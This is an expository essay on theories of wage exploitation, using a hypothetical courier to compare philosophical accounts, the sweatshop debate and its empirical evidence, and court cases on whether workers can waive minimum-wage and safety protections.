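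Basic needs are an awkward guide to fair prices, though. Someone who buys one apple from a stall surely doesn't owe the seller enough to live on. Two very poor people can trade fairly without meeting each other's needs, and one rich person can underpay another for a yacht. If pay had to cover needs, the firm might owe a courier with three children more than a colleague with none for the same deliveries.

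In *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, Valdman (2009) argues that the deepest wrong is breaking a duty not to extract excessive benefits from people who cannot refuse, or cannot reasonably refuse. The courier can turn down 11 and take the other job at 10. If 10 is enough to live on decently, she can reasonably refuse, and the firm does not wrong her in this way. If 10 would leave her unable to pay her rent, whether the firm wrongs her depends on whether keeping nine tenths of the surplus is excessive. The account fits the case of the man in the pit well, because it applies however he got there. But it needs a standard for "excessive", so it faces the problem of the fair price again. It also seems to miss cases in which an employer badly underpays someone who could reasonably refuse.

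Vrousalis thinks exploitation is wrong because it involves domination, and that it need not be unfair. On his definition, a person dominates another if he takes advantage of his power over her in a way that disrespects her. This differs from the sense in which domination often means being subject to another's power to interfere with one's choices without effective checks. An employer economically exploits a worker if, within a systematic relationship, it uses her economic vulnerability to take the fruits of her labour. She is vulnerable in this sense because she owns less wealth and less of the means of production than the employer does.

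Vrousalis adapts the fable of the ant and the grasshopper to separate this from unfairness. The grasshopper sings all summer and needs shelter in winter. The ant, who worked, could shelter him without losing anything.

| What the ant does | The ant ends with | The grasshopper ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 |
| Shelters him in return for sweatshop work | 12 | 2 |
| Shelters him for free | 10 | 3 |

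The grasshopper has only himself to blame for his position. Vrousalis still thinks the ant exploits him by demanding sweatshop work, because the ant treats the grasshopper's need as an opportunity to get richer.

If the courier depends on a firm that owns far more than she does, and the firm uses this to keep part of what her work earns, it exploits her when it pays 11 an hour and probably when it pays 19. The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that using someone's weakness for profit seems wrong only when the terms are also unfair. A sandwich seller profits from his customers' hunger, for example, but this doesn't seem wrong if his prices are fair. Vrousalis (2016) replies that Arneson's own account misses some real cases of exploitation and makes the concept trivial, because exploitation would then depend entirely on unfairness. Arneson's objection seems stronger the closer the courier's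 pay gets to 20, because if the firm kept only 1 an hour and treated her well, it would be hard to say what she had to complain about.

The accounts give quite different verdicts on the courier:

| Account | Does the firm exploit her at 11? | Would a rise to 19 end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Going rate (Locke) | Only if it pays her less because of her particular need | Yes, if 19 is at least the going rate |
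| Competitive price (Wertheimer) | Yes, if fair competition would have raised her pay | Very likely |
| Surplus value (Marx) | Yes | No |
| Unequal property (Roemer) | Capitalists as a class do, if couriers would do better with an equal share | Only if an equal share would bring no more than 19 |
| Past injustice (Steiner) | Only if a past wrong lowered her pay | Yes, unless she would otherwise have earned more |
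| Respect (Sample) | Yes, if her basic needs go unmet or the firm profits from injustice | Probably |
| Excessive benefit (Valdman) | Yes, if she cannot reasonably refuse and 9 is excessive | Probably |
| Domination (Vrousalis) | Yes, if it uses her dependence to profit | Probably not |

Two critics can therefore agree that the firm exploits the courier but disagree about the remedy. A follower of Wertheimer wants her to get a raise. A follower of Marx or Vrousalis would see a raise as an improvement, but would say the firm still exploits her as long as it owns the business and profits from her need to work there.

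### One employer or a whole system

Exploitation is transactional when the unfairness lies in a particular deal between particular people. It is structural when the rules of an economy or another institution unfairly benefit one group at the expense of another. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) criticises applied philosophers for often defining exploitation so narrowly that they leave out its social context.

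In a transactional case the employer is responsible, because it sets the pay and could raise it. Ferguson adds a condition about the exploiter's beliefs. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an employer exploits a worker only if it gains unfairly from her and believes, or ought to have believed, that these gains wrong her. Because of the "ought to have" clause, a slave owner who sincerely believed in a natural hierarchy of races would still be an exploiter, since he had plenty of evidence against that belief.

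The person who sets the pay may not be the one who profits. Malmqvist and Szigeti note in *Exploitation and Joint Action* that philosophers have mostly ignored cases in which the exploiter's gains go to somebody else. A depot manager on a fixed salary might hold couriers' pay at 11 to benefit the shareholders. If exploiters must gain personally, the manager is not exploiting the couriers, even though she decided what to pay them.

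Responsibility is harder to assign when exploitation is structural. The philosopher Gabriel Wollner calls a structure exploitative if someone's position in it means she must take unfair advantage of others to maximise her revenue. Suppose every delivery firm in town pays 11 and customers always choose the cheapest. A firm that paid 14 might lose its orders and close, so no firm could end the exploitation alone. It also makes little sense to blame the market, which has no interests and gains nothing. Most of the responsibility falls on the people who make and enforce the rules about property, work and welfare, and on those who profit from these rules and resist changing them.

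The firms may still be partly to blame. Vrousalis imagines three weak thugs who could beat a man up only if they acted together. One of them demands the man's money, gets it and runs off without sharing. He needed the others there to do this, but he still dominates the victim. Similarly, an employer may have power over a worker only because other employers offer nothing better, but it can still be responsible for how it uses that power. A firm that barely breaks even has a better excuse for low pay than one that makes 9 an hour from each courier and could raise pay without closing.

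### Can consent cancel the unfairness?

Suppose that pay of 11 is unfair. Ferguson (2024) argues in *Exploitation's grounding problem* that the firm still does not wrong the courier if her consent is valid. Ferguson accepts that unfair terms are wrong unless something cancels the wrong, but thinks valid consent cancels it, much as a boxer's consent makes punches permissible that would otherwise be assault.

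On the will theory of rights, a right includes the power to waive it, so the courier can waive her right to fair terms. On the interest theory, rights exist to protect people's interests, so she might have a right to fair pay that she cannot waive. Ferguson replies that fair pay serves her interests best, unfair pay less well, and no job worst. If her interests are strong enough to give her a right against unfair pay, they should also give her a right to be hired, and few think that every firm has a duty to hire her. An interest theorist could answer that whether someone has a right also depends on how much it would demand of others. Paying the workers it hires fairly demands much less of a firm than hiring everyone who would benefit.

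The other argument starts from gifts. Ferguson had an old smartwatch worth about $75 and thought of selling it to a neighbour for $20, but gave it away. If he may sell it for $75 or give it away, it would be odd if the neighbour wronged him by paying $20. Since people may work for a fair wage or for nothing, Ferguson concludes that they may agree to work for an unfair wage in between.

But someone who sells a neighbour a watch cheaply as a favour does not want more money, whereas the courier would happily take 15. Ferguson answers that the two deals can look identical from outside, so whether the buyer did wrong would depend on luck. This answer is weaker in many wage bargains. If the courier asked for 15 and the firm refused, the firm knows she isn't doing it a favour.

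If Ferguson is right, exploitation in a deal that benefits both sides is wrong only when the worker's consent is invalid. An employer can invalidate it by lying about the job, rushing her so that she cannot think properly, or threatening something it has no right to do. If the firm has a duty to rescue the courier from destitution, it coerces her by threatening to leave her there unless she accepts 11, and the unfair pay makes that wrong worse. If it has no such duty, it may threaten to hire somebody else, and it wrongs nobody by paying unfairly. Ferguson thinks many sweatshop workers are in this second position, since they understand the terms and prefer the job to their alternatives.

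This argument is separate from the nonworseness claim, which holds that a consensual deal good for both sides cannot be morally worse than no deal. Ferguson acknowledges that the argument has limits. The pay remains unfair even if the firm does no wrong by offering it. A deal can still be wrong because it harms third parties. Whether outsiders may interfere is a separate question, and Ferguson thinks the answer depends on the effect on workers' welfare as a group. The argument also does not straightforwardly apply to theories such as Roemer's, which concern distribution across a whole economy.

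It may also leave the domination account unrefuted, since Vrousalis (2022), in *Exploitation as domination*, holds that domination cannot be reduced to unfairness or defective consent. In his earlier article, he imagines twins with equal property who freely agree to toss a coin, with the loser becoming the winner's slave for life. Both consent and the odds are even, but the winner dominates the loser. Ferguson notes that most people deny that anyone has the moral power to sell herself into slavery, though they accept that she can rent out her labour. For this example to count against an ordinary employer, Vrousalis would have to show that a job the courier can quit gives the firm a similar kind of power over her.

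## If the job is better than nothing, can offering it be wrong?

Even if Ferguson is mistaken and the courier's consent does not cancel the unfairness of her pay, the delivery firm has another defence. It pays her 11 an hour, 1 more than she could get elsewhere, and it had no duty to hire her. If it had never opened in her town, she would earn 10 and nobody would accuse it of exploiting her. It seems strange that the firm could act wrongly by making her better off.

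Alan Wertheimer gave this reasoning its name, the nonworseness claim. In steps, it goes like this:

1. The firm may hire nobody.
2. The courier is better off with the job at 11 than without it.
3. She consents, and the deal harms nobody else.
4. So offering her the job at 11 cannot be morally worse than offering her nothing.
5. So the offer is not wrong, or at least not seriously wrong.

According to Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Wertheimer attributed the argument to an imaginary exploiter and did not accept it. But it has force. Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, imagines two American electronics firms. People condemn the first for the wages it pays in Chinese sweatshops. They praise the second for keeping production at home in automated California factories, although it does nothing for poor workers in China.

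"Worse" in step 4 can mean that the outcome is worse or that the act is more wrong, and Faraci thinks the argument switches between these meanings. If a surgeon kills one patient and uses the organs to save five others, more people survive, but most of us think the surgeon acts wrongly. Similarly, the outcome may be better if the courier earns 11 rather than 10, even if the firm wrongs her in bringing it about.

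Faraci also asks what would happen if we dropped consent from the argument. Someone could then claim that forcing a worker into a job is fine as long as she gains from it. Anyone who objects to forced labour would reply that their objection never depended on whether the worker gains, and a critic of unfair pay can reply to the original argument in the same way.

### The paradox of exploitation

Ferguson showed that a slightly stronger version of the nonworseness claim is one of four plausible ideas that cannot all be true. He called this the paradox of exploitation.

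- **Fairness:** a deal is permissible only if its terms are fair.
- **Nonworseness:** a consensual deal that benefits both sides and harms nobody else is morally better than no deal.
- **Ranking:** a permissible act is always morally better than a wrong one.
- **Freedom to refuse:** people ordinarily have no duty to make a deal just because both sides would gain.

Suppose fair pay for the courier is 15. Hiring her at 11 is then wrong under the fairness idea, and not hiring her is even worse under the nonworseness idea. Nothing worse than a wrong act can be permissible under the ranking idea, so the firm acts wrongly if it doesn't hire her. But this contradicts the firm's freedom to refuse to hire her.

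Ferguson's first solution to the paradox was to weaken the nonworseness idea. If several deals would benefit both sides, he argued, at least one must be better than no deal, but the others need not be. Hiring the courier at 15 can then be better than not hiring her, while hiring her at 11 is worse. Parfit reaches a similar result in *Acts and Outcomes* (1996). Suppose we could save one of a stranger's arms by making a great sacrifice. Doing so might be heroic if we had no other way to help. But if the same sacrifice could save both arms, Parfit thinks it would be wrong to save only one, and worse than doing nothing.

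The stranger would surely disagree with that ranking, and so would the courier, who prefers 11 to no offer. Anyone who accepts the ranking has to say that an act can be morally worse than doing nothing even though it is better for the only person it could wrong. In his later work, Ferguson instead holds that valid consent makes unfair terms permissible, so he gives up the fairness idea.

Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, rejects the ranking idea. He uses a case from the philosopher Joe Horton, in which a building is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by can save one child by holding open a small gap, or both by holding open a larger one. Either choice will crush both her arms. It is permissible for her to do neither, but it seems wrong to save just one.

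Muñoz explains this by separating moral reasons from prerogatives, which are permissions to avoid a sacrifice. The passer-by has most reason to save both children and least reason to save neither. But she has a prerogative to keep her arms, so it is permissible for her to save neither. That prerogative doesn't excuse saving only one, because she would lose her arms whether she saved one child or both. Doing nothing can therefore be permissible and saving one child wrong, even though doing nothing is not the better act.

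In the building case, the passer-by can save the second child without any extra sacrifice, whereas paying the courier 15 instead of 11 costs the firm 4 an hour. Muñoz recognises that this difference is a problem. He thinks that giving up the ranking idea removes the conflict among the other three, but that philosophers still need to explain why employers have no prerogative to enrich themselves through unfair terms.

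Horton denies that exploiters are morally free to walk away. In Muñoz's account of Horton's example, Bob needs $1,000 for treatment to save his sight, and a sweatshop owner offers him the money for 100 days' work at 16 hours a day. Horton holds that it is wrong not to spare a person serious harm when you can do so without loss to anyone and without breaking another moral rule. Bob's labour is worth far more than $1,000 to the owner, who could ask for less work in better conditions and still break even. Horton therefore concludes that walking away is wrong too. Brian Berkey also accepts the nonworseness claim in *Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation* (2019), but argues that multinational firms have positive duties to the global poor.

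If living on 10 an hour would seriously harm the courier, Horton's principle applies to her as well. The firm could pay her up to 20 without losing money, so it must not leave her without an offer. Meeting this duty costs the firm nothing compared with not hiring her, but it could take away all the profit the firm makes from employing desperate people.

Muñoz objects that there may be no fairer deal that leaves the exploiter no worse off. Many foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and if they quit, they must find another employer within two weeks or leave the country. The government may have no idea which fairer rules would leave it no worse off, but it would be odd if the wrongness of the present rules depended on whether such rules exist. Horton could reply that exploitation is wrong only when such an alternative exists, though this would excuse some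 employers who seem to be taking unfair advantage.

### Free to refuse, but not to deal unfairly

Many critics of sweatshops say that a firm need not hire anyone, but must pay fairly if it does. Wertheimer called this kind of view an interaction principle, because the duty arises only when people deal with each other.

In a case that Zwolinski and the economist Benjamin Powell discuss, a boat owner will save a drowning man only if the man pays $10,000. The price seems outrageous, but most people think that refusing to save him would also be wrong. The case therefore doesn't isolate the conditional duty to offer fair terms if one makes an offer at all.

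*Exploitation as a Path to Development* (Barnes 2013) offers a better test. A tow-truck driver who normally charges $10 finds a motorist stuck in a ditch during a snowstorm and demands $200. The motorist is in no immediate danger but would pay up to $250 to avoid waiting. If we add that the driver is off duty and could go home, refusing to help seems permissible. Charging $200 still looks unfair, even though the motorist gains $50 by accepting. A defender of the nonworseness claim could agree that the price is unfair but deny that charging it is a serious wrong, and some people probably share that intuition.

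The conditional duty also needs an explanation. Zwolinski asks why a firm that gives poor workers some help should have to give more, when most people give none and do nothing wrong. Faraci agrees that some duties of this form would be bizarre, such as a rule that people may give nothing to charity but must give 10% of their income if they give anything. But he thinks employment is different, because the employer takes a share of what the two sides produce together.

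Kates illustrates this point with a cake. If Ann bakes it alone, she may offer Ben as thin a slice as she likes. If Ann supplies the oven and ingredients and Ben does the baking, the cake belongs to both, so Ann cannot decide his share alone. Ben would have had no cake without her oven, but Ann also needed his skill. Kates concludes that each has a claim in proportion to their contribution. By the same reasoning, the courier has a claim to part of what her deliveries earn, whatever pay she agreed to.

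He leaves open how to measure the contributions. The 20 an hour depends on the firm's customers as well as on the courier's riding, and we can't tell from his argument alone whether her fair pay is 12 or 18. The argument also fits jobs better than rescues. The motorist did nothing to produce the towing service, so she seems to have no claim of this kind against the driver. Kates accepts a similar result for shops that raise prices in an emergency. He thinks they may act wrongly without exploiting anyone.

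Powell and Zwolinski also argue that a worker can waive any duty the employer has to pay her fairly in order to get the job. Faraci compares the worker to a creditor who is owed $100 but accepts $50 because she has no way to recover the full amount. The debtor still owes the rest. This comparison helps only if the worker had a claim to fair pay that did not depend on the bargain. Kates's argument would supply such a claim, but Powell and Zwolinski would dispute it.

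Kates argues that if one worker accepts less than her fair share, the employer has less reason to pay other workers theirs. He thinks this gives her a moral reason not to waive the employer's duty to pay her fair share when many people are looking for work. When jobs are plentiful, accepting less may do the other workers little harm.

### The argument over sweatshops

Zwolinski argued against bans and boycotts on the grounds that they may take away a worker's best option, and he took her choice of the job as evidence that it is her best option. In *Answering the Left-Libertarian Critique of Sweatshops* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians), which summarizes the position he defends with Powell, he adds that workers also say they prefer these jobs.

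The sociologist Robert Ross described Chentex, a garment factory in Nicaragua where workers earned 30 to 40 cents an hour, less than 1% of the retail price of the jeans they sewed. But garment workers there could earn two or three times the country's average income per head.

Powell and Zwolinski argue that such comparisons with retail prices exaggerate what employers can afford. If a worker gets $1 for making a shoe that sells for $100, most of the other $99 pays for materials, transport, advertising and the shop's markup. They say the rate of profit is generally no higher than in other competitive industries. But doubling her pay would add only $1 to the cost of a $100 shoe. The brand might easily absorb that, but a contractor competing with other factories for the brand's orders might not be able to, and Barnes notes that multinational firms usually contract production out.

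Barnes focuses on unfairness in the terms of a particular deal, which he calls micro-unfairness. Some writers think this approach cannot condemn sweatshops, because many workers compete for the jobs and so the wage is the market wage. Barnes answers that Wertheimer's standard is the wage in a hypothetical fair market, and an actual market full of desperate workers may be nothing like that. Past injustice makes it more likely that workers have accepted unfair terms, though it doesn't make every deal unfair.

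Barnes does not try to work out what the hypothetical wage would be, so his argument makes the charge plausible but does not prove it against any particular factory. Kates doubts that the standard would help workers much. He thinks that even in a perfectly competitive market, the number of people seeking sweatshop jobs would keep wages below what workers contribute.

Zwolinski thinks it is incoherent to condemn firms that employ the foreign poor on bad terms but not firms that never employ them. Barnes objects that the nonworseness claim starts from the workers' present poverty and leaves out how they became poor. He argues that rich countries have shaped the world economy in ways that harm poor ones, and that firms which benefit have a responsibility to help change this. If he is right, a firm that stays away from poor countries may have duties there too. This partly answers Zwolinski's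 complaint, but it doesn't show that the firm has a duty to open a factory.

### Are the jobs really better?

The nonworseness claim assumes that the worker gains. The economist Joan Robinson remarked that being exploited by capitalists is miserable, but far less miserable than not being exploited at all. Blattman and Dercon (2012) set up a randomised trial of factory jobs in Ethiopia to test this idea.

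Five firms agreed to choose workers at random from a pool of applicants. The trial assigned nearly 1,000 applicants to one of three groups:

- a job offer from one of the firms
- a grant of about $300, close to a year's income in the firms, with business training
- a control group that received neither

In *The impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial work on income and health*, Blattman and Dercon report that the job offer doubled people's exposure to industrial work over the first year, but most of those who took the jobs quit within months. The factories offered more and steadier hours, but wages were low and conditions were risky. After a year, the offer had made no difference to employment or income, and the extra industrial work had significantly increased health problems. The grant and training raised earnings by 33% and also gave people steadier hours.

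Applicants mostly used the factory jobs to get through a difficult period, such as after a sudden loss of income. Blattman says on his blog that most of them did not like the work. Their choices are therefore weaker evidence for Zwolinski's position than they first appear. The fact that they applied shows that the job looked like their best option at the time, but many later quit, which suggests that it did not remain the best for long. Still, a job that helps someone through a hard month can be valuable even if it leaves her annual income unchanged, and a ban would also take away that help.

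Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2022), in *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth*, found that the differences between the three groups had almost disappeared after five years. The gains from the grant had faded as people left their small businesses, and the harm to health also appeared to be temporary.

This is good evidence that missing out on one of these jobs left the average applicant little worse off. It is much weaker evidence about sweatshops in general, since it comes from five firms in one country, where workers could and did leave. The trial also cannot show how a whole new industry affects a region. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that summarises the study, notes that a highly developed industrial sector may bring competition and wage growth. That would raise pay for the control group too, so comparing the groups would not reveal the increase.

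During the 1990s, activists campaigned against conditions in Indonesian factories that made clothes and shoes for foreign brands. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), the economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse compared wage growth at the targeted foreign-owned and exporting factories with wage growth elsewhere. They found that the campaigns led to large increases in real wages. Investment and profits fell, and smaller factories became more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on total employment. Evidently, at least some of these firms could pay more. Workers at the factories that closed may still have lost out, even if others found jobs elsewhere.

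### Wrong, blameworthy or illegal

A critic of a low-paid job needs separate arguments to show that the employer wrongs the worker, that outsiders may blame the employer, and that the state should ban the job.

Faraci argues that an employer can act wrongly in offering a deal even when outsiders should leave it alone. The employer could pay fairly and chooses not to. But if outsiders can only allow the unfair deal or make the employer withdraw it, stopping it leaves the worker with nothing. Similarly, if nobody else can reach the drowning man and the boat owner won't lower the price, bystanders should let him pay the $10,000, though their reasons for not interfering don't justify the price.

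Offering an unfair wage may not always be wrong. Berkey imagines an employer choosing between hiring a very poor worker at an unfair wage and a well-off worker at a fair one, and suggests that hiring the poor worker might be better overall. Kates can accept this because he thinks other moral considerations can outweigh the duty to pay fairly. But the example doesn't justify paying the poor worker unfairly when the employer could easily hire that worker at a fair wage.

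Outsiders have more reason to blame a brand that could pay a little more for each shoe than a contractor that would lose its only customer if it raised wages. Barnes also draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea that people who take part in an unjust system share a responsibility to improve it, even when they are not to blame for it. A shopper might then have reason to press a brand for better wages even though she is not guilty of underpaying anyone. But if she joins a boycott, she also has to consider whether the workers will lose their jobs as a result.

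A ban needs still more justification, because its effects depend on how employers respond. Barnes says that he, like almost all critics of sweatshops, does not want governments simply to close them, and he would tolerate some exploitative jobs if better terms were not available soon. The Indonesian campaigns suggest that outsiders can sometimes raise pay without reducing total employment, so the choice is not always between a bad job and no job. A law that sets minimum terms is also different from one that closes the factory. Kates does not argue for a minimum-terms law, but his point about waivers suggests one reason for it. A worker who could hold out for fair pay may lose that chance if the next applicant is free to accept less.

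## Why can workers not sign away the minimum wage or safety rules?

A minimum wage stops workers from undercutting one another only if none of them can agree to less. Most wage and safety laws therefore create rights that workers cannot waive. By contrast, nineteenth-century judges in England and America usually held that a worker who knew a job was dangerous and stayed in it had accepted the danger. Lawyers call this assumption of risk.

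### Complaining and staying

In 1835, an English butcher called Thomas Fowler sent his servant Charles Priestley to market on a wagon loaded with mutton. The wagon gave way and Priestley broke his thigh. A jury awarded him damages, but in *Priestley v Fowler* (1837) the Court of Exchequer overturned the award. The judges reasoned partly that a servant may refuse work he thinks unsafe, and that Priestley probably knew at least as well as his master whether the wagon was overloaded.

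Five years later, Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts decided the case of a train driver named Farwell, who lost a hand because a colleague had set a switch wrongly. Shaw held that Farwell could not sue the railway, although a passenger probably could have for the same injury. He reasoned that a worker takes on the ordinary risks of his job, including his colleagues' mistakes, and that his pay presumably reflects them.

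The House of Lords retreated from this approach in 1891. According to E-Law Resources' *Smith v Baker & Sons*, Smith's job was to hold a drill while two other men took turns hammering it. A nearby crane swung stones overhead. Smith had complained about the danger but carried on working, and a stone fell on his head. The Lords held that continuing to work despite knowing of a risk does not by itself bar a claim. Whether a worker has agreed to the risk is a question of fact, and they found no evidence that Smith had.

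Some earlier judges thought that an employer owes no duty of care to a worker who consents to a risk. *Assumption of Risk and Negligence* (1957) contrasts this with the view that consent matters only once the worker has shown that the employer was negligent. Two speeches in Smith's case are the main authority for the latter view.

American courts were slower to change. The Massachusetts judge Oliver Wendell Holmes (1900) wrote the opinion in *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co*. Lamson had painted hatchets for the company for many years. About a year before his accident, it installed new drying racks, which Holmes assumed were dangerous. When Lamson complained, the company told him to use the racks or leave, according to Quimbee's *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co*. He stayed, and a hatchet fell on him. Holmes held that Lamson had taken the risk, even if he stayed partly because he was afraid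 of losing his job.

Smith and Lamson both complained and kept working, but only Holmes treated this as agreement. The English approach seems better, because staying shows only that a worker thought leaving would be worse than the danger. Leaving may be hard after many years with one employer.

Whether an employee had accepted the risk of injury became much less important after Britain, from 1897, and most American states, from the 1910s, introduced workers' compensation, which pays injured employees either way.

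### Bakers' hours and a chambermaid's pay

American judges also used freedom of contract to strike down laws. New York limited bakery workers to ten hours a day and sixty a week. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that this limit violated the freedom of bakers and their employers to agree on longer hours. The majority thought bakers could look after themselves and that baking was not unhealthy enough to justify the limit.

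Holmes, who had since joined the Supreme Court, dissented. He had ruled that Lamson accepted the risk of the racks by staying in his job, but he did not think the Constitution barred elected lawmakers from regulating such bargains. The two positions are consistent because the first applies only where no statute has changed the rule.

In *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, the economist Basu (2007) suggests that American courts' faith in freedom of contract may have been an important reason for the country's economic success, though he thinks they took it too far.

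The Supreme Court abandoned the approach in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937). Elsie Parrish was a hotel chambermaid in Washington state, where the minimum wage for women in her job was $14.50 for a 48-hour week. She had worked for less and sued for the difference. The Court upheld the minimum wage, again by five votes to four. It held that lawmakers may place reasonable limits on contracts to protect health and welfare, and may take account of workers' weak bargaining position. It also said that the community has to support workers whose employers pay them less than they can live on.

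### A night watchman and some unwilling employees

Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act the following year, setting a federal minimum wage and requiring extra pay for overtime. A worker whose employer broke these rules could claim the unpaid wages and an equal sum in damages. The Act had no provision on whether she could waive these claims.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil* (1945), a night watchman had worked overtime without the extra pay. Two years after he left, the bank gave him a cheque for the $423.16 it calculated that it owed him. In return, he signed a release of all his rights under the Act. He then sued for a further, equal sum in damages.

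The Court held that the release did not stop him, because there had been no genuine dispute about what the bank owed. Congress had passed the Act to prevent workers with little bargaining power from making contracts that endangered their health and efficiency. The Court reasoned that workers too weak to bargain over the minimum wage were also too weak to bargain over compensation for late payment. An employer whose workers were more willing to sign releases would also gain an advantage over its competitors.

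The damages also discourage employers from breaking the law. If the bank could always obtain a release by paying the $423.16 it already owed, it would lose nothing by withholding overtime pay and waiting to see whether anyone complained. Having to pay $846.32 when a worker complains makes withholding the money risky.

Three justices dissented because they thought the damages were an ordinary private claim, which a person may normally give up. They pointed out that Congress had removed from the bill a clause voiding waivers. The majority answered that if removing the clause made waivers valid, workers could waive the minimum wage as well, which would defeat the Act. The dissenters accepted that nobody could waive the basic wages. They also agreed that the release in a companion case was void, where a box-factory worker had signed for $500 when he and his employer both knew that more was due.

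Unlike these two workers, the people in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation et al. v. Secretary of Labor* (1985) said they did not want to be paid. The foundation was a religious organisation that ran service stations, hog farms, clothing shops and other businesses. Most of the "associates" who staffed them had been drug addicts, criminals or destitute before the foundation converted them. It paid them no cash salaries but gave them food, clothing and shelter. When the Labor Department sued over the treatment of about 300 associates, those who testified for the foundation insisted that they were volunteers, and one said that the thought of compensation was "totally vexing to my soul".

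The Court unanimously held that they were employees. They had depended on the foundation entirely, some for years, and must have expected food and shelter in return for their work, which made these benefits wages in another form.

The Court accepted that the associates might sincerely consider themselves volunteers. But if the Act exempted people who testified that they were volunteers, employers could pressure their workers to say so. Cheap labour at the foundation's businesses would also push down wages at their competitors. Some former associates described harsher conditions, with heavy fines for poor work and no food from the cafeteria for anyone who missed work through illness, though current associates disputed parts of this.

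The ruling may have changed little for the associates who were content. The foundation could count the reasonable cost of food and lodging towards their wages, and they could voluntarily return any cash they were paid. They could still in effect work for free, but they could not bind themselves in advance to work for less than the minimum wage.

Ferguson argued that if people may work for nothing, they may also agree to work for an unfair wage. The Court's distinction suggests a practical reason for treating the two differently. A worker who already has her wages can keep them by doing nothing, but if an employer can ask for a waiver before hiring her, she may have to give up the wages to get the job.

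### Where a signature still counts

European Union law limits the working week to an average of 48 hours, including overtime, but lets member states allow individual workers to opt out. Employers may not punish workers who refuse, and must keep records of those who agree for the authorities to check.

In *Pfeiffer* (2004), the German Red Cross employed ambulance workers under contracts that referred to a collective agreement, which allowed an average working week of up to 49 hours. The EU's Court of Justice held that each worker must consent to the opt-out individually, expressly and freely, so the reference was not enough. It reasoned that the worker is the weaker party and an employer could otherwise restrict her rights without her real agreement. These conditions make the opt-out much harder to abuse than a clause in small print. Still, a new employee who receives the opt-out form with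 her contract may doubt that it is safe to refuse.

Consent can also defeat a claim when workers choose to break a safety rule. In a British case from 1964, two brothers who worked with explosives tested a detonator without taking shelter, although a colleague would have been back within minutes with wires long enough to do it safely. It exploded and injured both. One brother sued their employer, arguing that it was responsible for the other's part in the accident. The House of Lords rejected the claim because the brother who sued had willingly taken the risk. Unlike Lamson's employer, the brothers' employer had not told them to accept the danger or leave.

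Settlements are harder to classify. If a worker and her employer honestly disagree about whether she worked 50 hours or 44, a settlement based on 47 may not give up anything she was owed. In the night watchman's case, the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether workers could settle genuine disputes. A year later, in *Schulte v. Gangi* (1946), it held that employers could not escape damages by settling a genuine dispute over whether the Act covered their workers, but it left open the question of disputes over hours. Many lower courts have since required a judge or the Labor Department to approve settlements, while some enforce private settlements of genuine disputes over hours.

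American workers can also sign away their right to sue in court. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld agreements that required employees to bring claims individually before a private arbitrator. Epic, a software company, had emailed the agreement to its staff and treated anyone who kept working as having accepted it. Holmes similarly treated Lamson as having accepted a risk by staying in his job.

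In theory, a worker who signs an arbitration agreement keeps her right to the minimum wage but must claim it in arbitration instead of in court. But in a case against the accounting firm Ernst & Young, a federal court found that an employee would probably have to spend $200,000 in arbitration to recover $1,867.02 in overtime and an equal amount in damages. At that cost, the right is worth little to a worker who must claim alone. In 2022, Congress allowed people who allege sexual harassment or assault to go to court despite an arbitration clause.

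### Testing the reasons for a floor

Courts most often cite unequal bargaining power as the reason workers cannot waive these protections. It explains the rule quite well for the minimum wage. If a firm can hold a courier's pay at 11 because she has no better option, it can also make her sign a waiver before it hires her. A waivable minimum of 15 would therefore leave her pay at 11.

Basu argues that inequality alone is not a sufficient reason to set contracts aside. If courts cancelled agreements because one party was much richer, rich people would refuse to deal with poor people, who would then find it harder to get loans and other things they need. This is a strong objection to judges cancelling deals unpredictably after the event, but a weaker one to a minimum wage, which employers know before they hire. A minimum wage can still shut people out of work if it is too high. In the earlier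 example, the courier's work is worth 20 an hour to the firm, so a minimum of 15 could raise her pay by 4, while a minimum of 21 would end the job.

Workers may also misjudge what they are agreeing to. A person can see a loose hatchet rack, but she may not know what twenty years of stone dust will do to her lungs. If ignorance were the only problem, telling her would be enough. But Smith and Lamson understood the danger well enough to complain about it, so a rule protecting workers like them needs another justification.

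One reason is that waiving these protections can harm other people. An injured worker's family and neighbours, for example, often have to look after him. The judges in Parrish's case made a similar argument that the public has to support workers whose wages are too low to live on. That argument is weaker if employers respond to a minimum wage by cutting jobs, because a worker who loses her job may need even more public support than one on low pay.

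Another reason is that workers compete with each other. In the case about the religious foundation, the Court cited an earlier decision upholding a ban on making embroideries at home. It reasoned that if some people could work at home for less, the much larger number of factory workers would lose their minimum wage too.

### Basu on one waiver and many

Basu develops this concern about competition into an argument that economists who favour free contract might accept. He agrees with them that the state should normally allow a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. He imagines a firm that offers excellent pay and holidays but openly reserves the right to sexually harass its workers. If one worker knowingly accepts, she and the firm both expect to gain, and no other worker notices any difference.

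However, when the state makes such contracts legal, it allows all of them. Many firms may start to offer them, and the terms of jobs without harassment may get worse. Workers who would never sign such a contract would then have worse options.

Suppose every worker's job is worth 10 to her when the law forbids waivers, and a worker willing to sign a waiver values the extra pay at 2 more than what she gives up. If she alone signs, she gets 12 and everyone else still gets 10. If waivers become common, they reduce the value of every job, perhaps by 4 or perhaps by only 1.

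| | Waivers forbidden | Waivers common, jobs worth 4 less | Waivers common, jobs worth 1 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker who would sign | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Worker who would refuse | 10 | 6 | 9 |

If jobs lose 4 in value, everyone is worse off than under a ban, even the people who sign. Each of them still has a good reason to sign, because refusing would leave her with 6 instead of 8. No worker can restore the better terms alone, so they need a rule that binds them all.

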